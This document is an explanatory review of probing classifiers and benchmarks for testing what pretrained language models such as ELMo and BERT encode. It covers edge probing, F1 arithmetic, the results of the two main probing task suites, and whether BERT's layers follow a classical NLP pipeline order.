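# Probing classifiers and language benchmarks as tests of what pretrained representations encode

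## Representations, probes and benchmarks

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a large body of plain text, without labels for grammar or meaning. It turns text into vectors, lists of several hundred numbers that other programs can use to label sentences, answer questions or find names. Nobody can tell by reading 768 decimals whether a word is a noun, so researchers test the vectors indirectly, in two ways. In the first, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a linguistic property such as part of speech from the vectors alone. In the second, they train the whole model further on a benchmark, a public dataset of tasks with known answers, and count how often it gets new examples right. Scores on both kinds of test are often high, but researchers disagree about how far they show that a model knows grammar or understands language. Much of the disagreement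 is about details of how the tests work.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Each token has a starting vector, which is the same wherever the token appears, apart from a component for its position. Each layer of the network then computes a new vector for every token from the vectors in the layer below, including those of other tokens. Five tokens and twelve layers therefore produce sixty vectors in addition to the five starting ones. Each of these vectors is a *representation*, and the network that produces them is the *encoder*.

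Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, give an example of what the layers have to achieve. In "The Met is closing soon", "Met" is a noun, the name of a museum, but the same letters also spell the past tense of "meet". A human reader can tell which is meant from "The" and "is". If a classifier receives only the vector for "Met" from a higher layer and still labels it a noun, that vector should contain information from the two neighbouring words. One correct label could be luck, or the classifier might label "Met" a noun everywhere, so the argument needs many words and a comparison with vectors that carry no context.

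Vectors that vary with the surrounding words are *contextual*. Earlier methods such as GloVe gave each word one fixed vector. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) shows the difference with the word "play". Its fixed vector is closest to those of various nouns and verbs, many related to sport, such as "playing", "players" and "football". With contextual vectors, "play" in a sentence about baseball is closest to "play" in another sentence about sport, and "play" in a sentence about Broadway is closest to "play" in a sentence about actors in a theatre.

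Much of the early probing work used two encoders, ELMo and BERT. Peters and colleagues introduced ELMo, a pair of two-layer recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Using about 30 million sentences, they trained one network to run forwards and predict the next word, and the other to run backwards and predict the previous word. They then joined the two networks' vectors for each token.

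BERT is a Transformer, a network in which each layer mixes information from all the tokens at once. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and the large version has 24 layers and 340 million. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides and to tell whether one passage follows another.

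Most of today's generative models are also Transformers, but they work from left to right. They learn by predicting the next token, and a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for "Met" can therefore hold the hint from "The" but not the one from "is", which reaches only the vectors of "is" and the words after it. Anyone who probes a generative model has to take this into account when choosing which token's vector to use. Devlin and colleagues measured the effect of the restriction in a model the size of the smaller BERT. The score fell from 87.9 to 77.8 on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph, but only from 83.9 to 82.1 on MNLI, where it must judge how two sentences relate. These figures come from a small 2018 model and don't show how much the restriction affects the far larger models in use now.

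### What goes in, what training changes, what comes out

| | Probe on a frozen encoder | Fine-tuning on a benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Vectors from the encoder, for a word, a span or a sentence | The text itself |
| Weights that training changes | Only the probe's: 30,760 for a linear probe with 40 labels on vectors of 768 numbers | All of the encoder's (110 million in the smaller BERT) and a small output layer |
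| Result | Accuracy or F1 in predicting a linguistic label | Accuracy or F1 on the task |

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives a general scheme for probing. An encoder f produces a vector fₗ(x) at layer l from an input x, and a probe g maps that vector to a prediction of some property z. The researcher runs labelled sentences through f, stores the vectors, trains g on some of the vector-label pairs, and scores it on others. The encoder is *frozen* throughout, meaning that its pretrained weights do not change.

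The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector, W is a table of weights with one row per label, and b adds one number per label. Wh + b gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct label. Peters and colleagues trained a linear probe for part of speech on ELMo's first layer. It correctly labelled 97.3% of the words in a standard newspaper corpus, compared with 97.3% to 97.8% for systems built specifically for this task. Other probes have a hidden layer between input and output. Tenney, Xia and colleagues extended the design to pairs of spans, such as a verb and its object, in *What do you learn from context?* (2019), and called it edge probing.

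Belinkov's notation shows that a probing score depends on the probe, the probe's dataset, the encoder and the text the encoder was trained on. The 97.3% therefore describes the combination of all four, not ELMo alone.

*Fine-tuning* starts from the same pretrained weights but updates all of them. For tasks that need one label per text, BERT places a special marker token before the text, and the output layer multiplies the marker's final vector by a small table of weights. MNLI has three labels (the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither), so the smaller BERT needs 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights. For SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues add two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. If Tᵢ is the final vector of token i, the probability that the answer starts there is exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ), where the sum runs over all tokens in the paragraph. The model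 returns the span from i to j with the highest value of S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ.

The large BERT model reached 86.7% accuracy on MNLI and 94.9% on SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On SQuAD, a combination of seven BERT models reached an F1 of 93.2, compared with 91.2 for humans. Readers may conclude from a score above the human one that the model understands the paragraphs it is questioned on.

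A fine-tuned score is a poor guide to what the vectors held before fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues note that the marker's vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until it has been fine-tuned. On labelling names in news text, they report an F1 of 96.4 from fine-tuning the smaller BERT and 96.1 from frozen vectors. The frozen vectors may have held less than this small gap suggests, because the classifier on top of them was a two-layer recurrent network that processed the whole sentence and could combine the words itself. The same classifier reached 91.0 on BERT's starting vectors, which contain no context. The contextual vectors therefore added about five points, and a plain linear probe would have been a stricter test of what they held.

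### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of examples that receive the right label. It overstates how well a classifier performs when one label is much more common than the rest, so researchers prefer F1 in such cases.

Take 100 spans of text, of which 10 name a person. A classifier marks 8 spans as persons and is right about 6 of them. Its precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the real persons that it found, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

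F1 = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The classifier made six mistakes, two false alarms and four misses, so its accuracy is 94%. Its F1 is 0.67, which papers usually multiply by 100 and write as 67. A program that never marks anything would have an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero.

On SQuAD the same formula applies to the words of an answer. If the correct answer is "New York" and the model returns "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

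### The origin of probing

Probing grew out of dissatisfaction with benchmark scores. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, tested fixed word vectors in several languages instead of relying on the usual English word-similarity tasks, and Shi, Padhi and Knight, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, tested whether a translation system's encoder had learned grammar without being taught any. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, objected that scores on tasks like sentiment classification reveal little about what kind of information a sentence vector contains. They trained classifiers to predict simpler properties of the sentence, namely its length, its words and their order. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, raised the same objection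 and built ten such tasks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had applied the idea to image networks. They called their classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure.

The alternative name "diagnostic classifier" comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017; first version 2016). Hupkes and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to solve sums in words, such as "five minus (two minus three)", and studied how it did so. A system that solves each bracket separately should hold the value −1 after the word "three", while one that keeps a running total should hold 6, because 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Linear classifiers on the network's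 internal vectors recovered the running totals well (a correlation of 0.95 with the true values) and the bracket results badly (0.52). Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy. More generally, they took a classifier's accurate prediction of a value as an indication that the network computes that value.

### Decodable, used and understood

That rule combines two claims that later work has separated. A property is *decodable* from a representation if a probe of a stated kind can predict the property from that representation. A model *uses* the property if the property contributes to the model's output.

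Results from Adi and colleagues show that a classifier can decode a property from a representation even when no network has computed that property. Some of the sentence vectors they tested were simple averages of fixed word vectors. An average contains no count of words, yet classifiers predicted sentence length from it with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common of the eight length classes. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the particular words could not be the main explanation. Adi and colleagues explained that the more word vectors are averaged, the more their differences cancel out, and the shorter the average vector becomes. Averaging also discards word order, but a classifier could still predict which of two words came first in 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, because some words tend to come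 before others in English.

The words "of a stated kind" in the definition also matter, because decodability measures how accessible a property is to a given probe. Alain and Bengio point to a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, by which no layer can contain more information about the correct label than the layer before it. The text of a whole sentence therefore already contains all the information about its parts of speech that any layer could contain. Yet their linear probes did better at deeper layers. In an image network of 50 layers, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The layers rearrange the information so that it is easier for the probe to use. In a language model, they can move the hint from "The" and "is" into the vector for "Met", and shape that vector so that a linear classifier can pick out the nouns.

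A probe can show that a property is accessible but not that the model uses it, because the researcher trains the probe after the encoder and the encoder's own output plays no part in the probe's score. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method and notes that early work mostly assumed that models used the properties probes found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, still count probes among the most widely used tools in the field but make the same distinction. They accept a probe as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers, and as a source of hypotheses for experiments that alter the vectors and observe the output, but not as evidence that the model uses the information. They also caution that a low score does not show that the information is absent, since a more flexible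 probe may succeed where a linear one failed.

Saying that a model *understands* language is a much larger claim than saying that it encodes or uses a linguistic property. A model could use part of speech in every prediction and still have no grasp of what a sentence asserts, so even a perfect probing result, with proof that the model uses the property, would be almost no evidence of understanding. Benchmarks test understanding more directly, because they score the model's own answers on tasks that seem to require understanding from a human. They also provide evidence about use that a probe cannot, because a fine-tuned model that beats guessing must be using something in the text that correlates with the right answer, though the score does not show what. A model that scores 86.7% on MNLI may have worked out how the two sentences relate, or it may have found words that happen to correlate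 with one label in that dataset. Only examining the data and the model's errors can show which it did.

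## How edge probing works and what it first found

Many early probes received a single vector for a whole sentence, including those for the ten tasks that Conneau and colleagues built. Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence: its length, and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains. Three concern syntax: whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, how deeply phrases are nested (the depth of the parse tree), and which sequence of phrases forms the top level of the sentence. Conneau and colleagues class the other five as semantic: the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, whether its object is singular or plural, whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb, and whether two joined clauses are in reverse order.

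A high score on such a task doesn't show where in the sentence the information is. A probe given an average of fixed word vectors predicted the tense of the main verb with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The average doesn't mark which verb is the main one, and no verb form was the target in both the training and the test data. But verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the probe could score well by detecting the most common tense, without identifying the main verb.

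Tenney and colleagues designed edge probing to remove this uncertainty. Their probe receives vectors only for the words in question, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors.

### From two spans to a label

Linguists often draw the structure of a sentence as a graph, with labelled lines (edges) between words or phrases. Tenney and colleagues split these graphs into single edges and use each edge as one example for the probe. They write a labelled edge as {s⁽¹⁾, s⁽²⁾, L}, where s⁽¹⁾ and s⁽²⁾ are spans and L is the set of correct labels. Tasks on a single span, such as part-of-speech tagging, leave out s⁽²⁾.

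Semantic role labelling is the task of identifying who did what to whom. In the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream", counting tokens from zero, the verb "eat" is the span [1,2) and "strawberry ice cream" is [2,5), where the round bracket means that the end point is excluded. The correct label for this pair of spans is ARG1, the participant that the action affects. ARG0 is the one who acts. The probe predicts the label from the sentence in five steps.

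1. The frozen encoder processes the whole sentence and produces one vector eᵢ for each of the five tokens. In ELMo each vector has 1,024 numbers.
2. The probe projects the vectors down to 256 numbers: eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾eᵢ + b⁽ᵏ⁾. It learns one projection for the verb (k = 1) and another for the argument (k = 2), because it may need different information from each.
3. It combines the vectors within each span into one, by attention pooling. Each token gets a score zᵢ = W⁽ᵏ⁾eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, softmax turns the scores into weights aᵢ that sum to 1, and the span's vector is r⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. If "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" scored 0.5, 0.2 and 1.8, their weights would be 0.18, 0.14 and 0.68. The sum runs over the span only, so the vector for "I" plays no part.
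4. It joins r⁽¹⁾ and r⁽²⁾ end to end and feeds the resulting 512 numbers into a two-layer neural network, which outputs a vector h.
5. An output layer computes σ(Wh + b), where the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns each label's score into a probability. A score of 2.2 for ARG1 would give 0.90, and a score of −1.4 for ARG0 would give 0.20.

The probabilities need not sum to 1, because the probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the 66 role labels. Softmax would force the labels to compete, which would not suit tasks where several labels can be correct at once. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy,

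−Σₗ [yₗ log pₗ + (1 − yₗ) log(1 − pₗ)],

where pₗ is the probability of label l, and yₗ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. In the example, ARG1 adds −log 0.90 = 0.11 to the sum and ARG0 adds −log 0.80 = 0.22, so the mistaken 20% for ARG0 costs more than the missing 10% for ARG1.

The score is micro-averaged F1. It pools the yes-or-no decisions for all examples and labels and computes a single precision and recall from the totals, so common labels count for more than rare ones. Tenney and colleagues meant the probe to have little power of its own, but with ELMo its two projections alone have 524,800 weights. Later researchers asked how much of the task a probe of this kind can learn by itself.

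### The eight tasks

| Task | Example | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | "brand" in "it is a global brand" | noun |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" in the same clause | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | nominal subject |
| Named entities | "Disney" | organisation |
| Semantic roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" | ARG0, the one who acts |
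| Coreference | "Obama" and "the former president" | true, if both refer to the same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "endorsed" and "It" in "It endorsed the White House strategy" | awareness, existed after the event, and others |
| Relation classification | "burst" and "pressure" in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" | cause and effect |

Proto-roles break a role like "the one who acts" into finer properties, such as whether the participant is aware of the action or changes because of it. Tenney and colleagues used two datasets for this task, SPR1 and SPR2, and two for coreference. The main coreference data come from OntoNotes, a large hand-annotated corpus. The second set consists of Winograd sentences, where grammar leaves the pronoun ambiguous and the reader has to work out who is meant. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they"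 refers to the characters. The eight tasks are still in use, for instance in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025).

### What each comparison isolates

A reader can guess the role of "strawberry ice cream" from that phrase and the verb "eat" alone. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on the encoder's starting vectors, which don't depend on context, as a lexical baseline. "Mary" and "pushed" each have the same starting vector in "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary", so the baseline must give Mary the same role in both sentences and be wrong at least once. If contextual vectors do better, the difference comes from the surrounding words.

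Some of that difference might come from the network's design rather than its training. Even with random weights, a recurrent network carries information about earlier words forward to later ones. To measure this effect, Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's starting vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which rotate vectors without stretching them. The resulting encoder still mixes context into each vector, but training has not shaped how it does so.

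To test whether ELMo's vectors encode information from more distant words, Tenney and colleagues also replaced the projection in the lexical baseline with a convolution, a layer that computes each word's new vector from its own fixed vector and those of its neighbours. They tried one version with one neighbour on each side and another with two. If ELMo's vectors do no better than the convolution, they may contain nothing beyond what these neighbours supply.

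### Scores

The table gives the probe's F1 on fixed and contextual vectors. For the contextual scores, the probe learned a weighted sum of the encoder's layers for each task. "Gap closed" is the gain in F1 divided by the difference between 100 and the lexical baseline.

| Task | Training examples | ELMo, fixed → contextual | Gap closed | BERT-large, fixed → contextual | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
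| Part of speech | 2.1 million | 90.4 → 96.7 | 66% | 88.1 → 96.9 | 74% |
| Constituents | 1.9 million | 69.1 → 84.6 | 50% | 69.0 → 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 204,000 | 80.4 → 93.9 | 69% | 80.2 → 95.4 | 77% |
| Named entities | 128,000 | 92.0 → 95.6 | 44% | 91.8 → 96.5 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 599,000 | 74.1 → 90.1 | 62% | 76.5 → 92.3 | 67% |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 248,000 | 75.3 → 84.0 | 35% | 75.7 → 91.4 | 65% |
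| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 7,600 | 80.1 → 84.8 | 24% | 79.6 → 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 4,900 | 82.1 → 83.1 | 6% | 81.6 → 84.1 | 14% |
| Coreference, Winograd | 1,800 | 54.3 → 53.5 | −2% | 53.0 → 61.4 | 18% |
| Relation classification | 6,900 | 55.7 → 77.8 | 50% | 56.2 → 82.4 | 60% |
| Average | | 75.4 → 84.4 | | 75.2 → 87.3 | |

Context adds about nine points on average in ELMo and twelve in BERT-large. GPT, an early left-to-right Transformer, averaged 84.4, the same as ELMo. BERT-base, which is about the size of GPT but uses context on both sides of a word, averaged 86.3. GPT and BERT-base were also trained on different text. To test how much the type of text matters, Tenney and colleagues trained a copy of GPT on the news corpus used for ELMo, and its average rose by only 0.15 points.

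The random encoder did better than the lexical baseline, so the design of the network contributes something, but the learned weights account for over 70% of ELMo's gain. The convolution closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two. The version with two neighbours matched ELMo on constituents.

ELMo's vectors carry some information from distant words, though most examples don't need it. The convolution has an advantage over ELMo because it is part of the probe and learns from the labelled examples which neighbours matter, whereas ELMo learned from plain text without those labels. Tenney and colleagues also sorted the dependency examples by the number of tokens between a word and the word it depends on. ELMo's F1 fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight tokens between them, while the scores of the convolution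 and the random encoder dropped rapidly.

### Does context add more syntax than meaning?

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors improve on fixed ones largely in syntactic tasks, and therefore that contextual vectors encode syntax more than higher-level semantics. ELMo's results seem to support this. It gained 15.4 points on constituents and 13.6 on dependencies, but gained 1.0 on SPR2 and lost 0.8 on Winograd coreference.

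However, points gained are a poor measure for comparing tasks, because some tasks can be done much better than others from the words alone. A fixed vector for "brand" is nearly enough to label it a noun, so context can add at most 9.6 points to ELMo's part-of-speech score. It adds 6.3, which is small next to the gain on constituents but a larger share of the possible gain. Some lexical baselines are also high because the same spans recur in the training and test data, as Ray Choudhury and Kalra later found.

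The order of the tasks is less tidy when they are ranked by the share of the gap closed. ELMo closes more of the gap on semantic roles (62%) than on constituents (50%), and relation classification is level with constituents. BERT-large closes 65% of the gap on OntoNotes coreference, more than it does on constituents. The remaining contrast rests mainly on proto-roles and Winograd sentences, which are among the smallest datasets. The probe had 1,800 training examples for Winograd and 1.9 million for constituents. The 95% confidence interval is about one point either way for proto-roles and three for Winograd (six with BERT-large), so ELMo's differences of 1.0 and −0.8 points could both be zero. The vectors may lack the information these two tasks need, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn how to extract it.

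ELMo's largest gain over the lexical baseline, 22.1 points, was on relation classification, a task that is supposed to need semantic reasoning. Tenney and colleagues suspected that many examples can be classified from a single word, such as "caused" for cause and effect. The lexical baseline can't use that word because it lies outside the two spans. When they added a bag of words to the baseline, which lists the words in the sentence without their order, it recovered more than 70% of the gain. Most of the gain may therefore come from span vectors encoding that a word like "caused" occurs nearby, rather than from semantic reasoning.

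The best evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from a single task, semantic role labeling. Core roles, such as the one who acts, are closely tied to grammatical positions like subject and object, while non-core roles, such as purpose and cause, depend more on meaning. ELMo's lexical baseline scores almost the same on both, at 73.6 for core roles and 75.4 for non-core roles. Context adds 19.0 points for core roles but only 8.8 for non-core roles. With BERT-large, the gains are 18.3 and 10.0. Non-core roles have more types and fewer training examples, which could explain part of the gap, but this comparison avoids the difference in word priors.

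### The effect of supplying the spans

The probe is given the spans and only has to label them. For constituents, the dataset marks "is a global brand" as a phrase, and the probe predicts only its type, which the first word nearly determines. For dependencies, the dataset supplies the word on which another word depends. Much of the difficulty of parsing is in finding these phrases and links, so an F1 of 95.4 on dependencies does not mean that a probe can recover 95% of a sentence's structure. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that both find and label the structure. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) say in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* that semantic role labeling also becomes substantially easier when the spans are given.

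Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, ran a test without this help. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on about ten times as much text. A linear probe had to recover all the links in a sentence, either syntactic dependencies or semantic ones, which join words that belong together in meaning and skip empty words like "to". They compared the probe with a full parser, for which they fine-tuned the encoder. The probe scored 13.5 points below the parser on syntax (81.7 against 95.2) and 23.5 points below it on semantics (70.7 against 94.2). The probe got every link and label right in 13.9% of sentences for syntax and 3.1% for semantics, while the parser did so in about half of sentences for both.

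These results, from two tasks of the same kind with similar amounts of data, support the view that syntax is easier to extract. But the comparison favours syntax in one way, because Wu and colleagues predicted syntactic links with an algorithm that picks the best complete tree, which lets strong links correct weak ones. The semantic links don't have to form a tree, and the probe decided on each one separately.

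A more recent study tests semantic roles, too, without giving the probe the spans. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small left-to-right models on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million weights in its Transformer layers. They froze those layers and trained a probe to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. F1 ranged from 36 to 45, compared with 24 to 26 with random layer weights and 45 to 66 when the whole model was fine-tuned. The models are too small for a fair comparison with ELMo's 90.1, and the word vectors could change during probing, so the encoder was not completely frozen. Still, pretraining added 12 to 19 points over random layers, and fine-tuning the largest model added another 21.

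### The parallel suite of Liu and colleagues

At about the same time as Tenney and colleagues' work, *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced a suite of seventeen tasks. Its probe is linear and takes the vector of one word or the vectors of a pair of words. For a pair, the input is [w₁, w₂, w₁ ⊙ w₂], where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. Without this product, a linear probe could only add up a separate score for each word, and could not respond to how the two words fit together. The baseline is the same probe on GloVe vectors.

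The two suites give quite different impressions of named entities. In Tenney and colleagues' version, ELMo's starting vectors score 92.0 and its contextual vectors 95.6, which suggests that the words alone provide nearly all the information the probe needs. Liu and colleagues asked their probe to decide for every word whether it belongs to a name, and of what type. ELMo's starting vectors then scored 64.4 and its contextual vectors 82.9, well below the 91.4 of the best earlier system, and Liu and colleagues listed named entities among the probe's failures. The datasets and probes differ, but a large part of the contrast is probably because Tenney and colleagues' probe is given the span of each name, such as "Disney", and only has to choose its type.

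Liu and colleagues also thought their results pointed to stronger syntax than semantics, but their scores are more mixed. In one pair of tasks, the probe receives two linked words and must name the link. ELMo's best layer scored 96.1 on syntactic links, 18.6 points above GloVe, and 93.3 on semantic links, 21.5 points above GloVe. Wu and colleagues used the same type of semantic links. A probe seems able to name a semantic link about as well as a syntactic one when it is given the linked words, and the larger deficit in Wu and colleagues' test seems to come from having to find the links.

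Some purely semantic tasks showed even larger gains. For the role that a preposition marks, such as the place in "at this hotel" or the time in "in Oct 2007", ELMo scored 75.4 and GloVe 40.8. The best earlier system had reached 66.9. The role is hard to identify from the preposition alone, so context helps a lot. On coreference, by contrast, ELMo's best layer scored 72.9 and GloVe 73.0. BERT-large reached 81.1, so an encoder can do better than GloVe on this task.

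The linear probe also did poorly on some syntactic tasks. One of them asks for the label of the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, its "great-grandparent". The linear probe scored 67.5 on ELMo's vectors, and adding a hidden layer raised this to 78.8. A small recurrent network, which could combine the vectors of different words, scored 85.0 with slightly fewer weights than the hidden-layer probe. Liu and colleagues inferred from this improvement that ELMo's vectors did not contain all the information the task required. On named entities, the recurrent network did barely better than the hidden-layer probe, so the linear probe had been too weak for that task.

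The results from the two suites are thus too mixed to summarize as "syntax more than semantics". Core roles gain more than non-core ones, and proto-roles gain little, but prepositions and semantic links gain as much as syntactic tasks or more. The amount of training text may matter too. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied edge probing to encoders trained on different amounts of text. About 10 million words produced 90% of the improvement on syntactic tasks, while scores on semantic tasks were still rising slightly after 100 million. The encoders learned syntax sooner than semantics, but the difference was modest.

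Evidence from outside probing gives some support to a narrower claim. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of Transformer language models. In many of them, researchers tested whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence ("Many girls insulted themselves") than to an incorrect one ("Many girls insulted herself"). On the English benchmark BLiMP, median accuracy was over 85% for every type of agreement, but below 75% for several phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as quantifiers. These tests use no probes or spans, but they cover meaning only where it interacts with grammar, and more than half of the results in the review come from BERT and its variants.

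Edge probing tasks soon became too easy to show which good encoders were better. On five of the tasks, a model that Samuel and colleagues trained on 100 million words scored 95.3, while BERT-base, trained on about thirty times as much text, scored 93.9. An encoder with random weights scored 73.1. Changing how the first model learned to fill in hidden words moved its BLiMP score between 80.1 and 84.2, but its edge probing score stayed within 0.1 points.

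## Which layers hold which linguistic information

The edge probing scores for BERT came from a mixture of all its layers, so they don't show which layers supplied the information. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used the same eight tasks to investigate this in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. The pipeline in the title is the design of older language software, in which one program labelled parts of speech, the next used those labels to parse the sentence, and later ones used the parse to work out semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT's layers follow roughly the same order. Many researchers accepted this, but how much of it holds up depends on how one measures a task's position in the network.

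### Centre of gravity and expected layer

The first measure comes from the mixture itself. For each token i, the probe receives

hᵢ = γ Σₗ sₗ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, where s = softmax(a).

The sum runs over all layers, from l = 0 (the starting vectors) to the top layer L. Training sets the numbers a and the scaling factor γ together with the probe's own weights, separately for each task. The mixing weights sₗ indicate how much the probe draws on each layer. Their average position is the centre of gravity:

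centre of gravity = Σₗ l · sₗ

For the second measure, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. The first receives only the starting vectors, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full encoder. The gain from layer l is the difference in F1 between two neighbouring probes, Δₗ = F1ₗ − F1ₗ₋₁, and

expected layer = Σₗ l · Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ,

with both sums starting at layer 1. Examples that the probe can label from the starting vectors therefore don't count, and neither do those that it gets wrong even with all the layers. For the rest, the expected layer is roughly the average layer at which the probe first finds the right label.

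Take an encoder with four layers above its starting vectors, and suppose that probes for two tasks produced these numbers:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, mixing weight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Centre of gravity 2.0 |
| Part of speech, F1 with layers up to this one | 80 | 88 | 92 | 94 | 94 | Expected layer 1.6 |
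| Coreference, mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Centre of gravity 2.9 |
| Coreference, F1 with layers up to this one | 60 | 68 | 73 | 77 | 80 | Expected layer 2.1 |

For part of speech, the gains from layers 1 to 4 are 8, 4, 2 and 0 points, so the expected layer is (1×8 + 2×4 + 3×2 + 4×0) / 14 = 1.6. For coreference, they are 8, 5, 4 and 3, which gives 42/20 = 2.1. Both tasks gain most from layer 1, and coreference has the higher expected layer only because it gains more from the later layers.

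### The order in BERT-large

In the 24 layers of BERT-large, part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12 layers of BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Tenney and colleagues kept the weights frozen because further training can change the layers, especially the top ones. Named entities fit the order less well. The probe could label many of them from layer 1, but its score kept rising slowly in the higher layers, perhaps because some distinctions, such as organisation or country, need more context.

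The two measures place the tasks at very different depths. For many tasks, the largest gains in F1 fall in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The weights tend to be highest at or just after the last layer that improves the score. The layer identified as handling dependencies therefore varies with the measure. The weights for syntactic tasks tend to be concentrated on a few layers, while those for proto-roles and relation classification are spread almost evenly across the network.

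Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through BERT-base. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", "smoked" means "beat" and Toronto is a sports team. By layer 2 or 3, the probes had identified Toronto's semantic role as the participant that the action affects. They first labelled Toronto a place and switched to organisation between layers 3 and 7, so the role came before the correct entity type, the reverse of the average order. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the network used the role to correct the type, but the probes only show that the role became decodable first, not that it caused the change.

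### Is the order an artefact of the measure?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested statistically whether eight tasks follow the pipeline order across BERT's layers. A task's expected layer correlates strongly with its position in the pipeline (r = 0.933). Its centre of gravity correlates only weakly (r = 0.319), and chance could easily produce a correlation of that size (p = 0.44).

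Part of this discrepancy is weaker evidence against the pipeline order than it seems. Equal weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12 whatever the task, and the weights for proto-roles and relation classification are nearly equal. Niu and colleagues place these two tasks at the end of the pipeline, where a centre of gravity near the middle layers counts against the order, but Tenney and colleagues did not include them in the five-task order they reported.

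The same arithmetic is a bigger problem for expected layer. If every layer of BERT-large added the same number of points, the expected layer would be 12.5, though no layer would matter more than any other. According to Niu and colleagues, the largest gain for every task comes in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it comes in the first layer. As in the four-layer example, a task can then get a high expected layer because its gains are spread out, even if they aren't concentrated near the top. The evenness of the gains correlates with the pipeline order almost as strongly as expected layer does (0.869, ignoring the sign). Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present together throughout the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread. The data still support the weaker claim that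 probes for coreference keep benefiting from additional layers for longer than probes for part of speech do.

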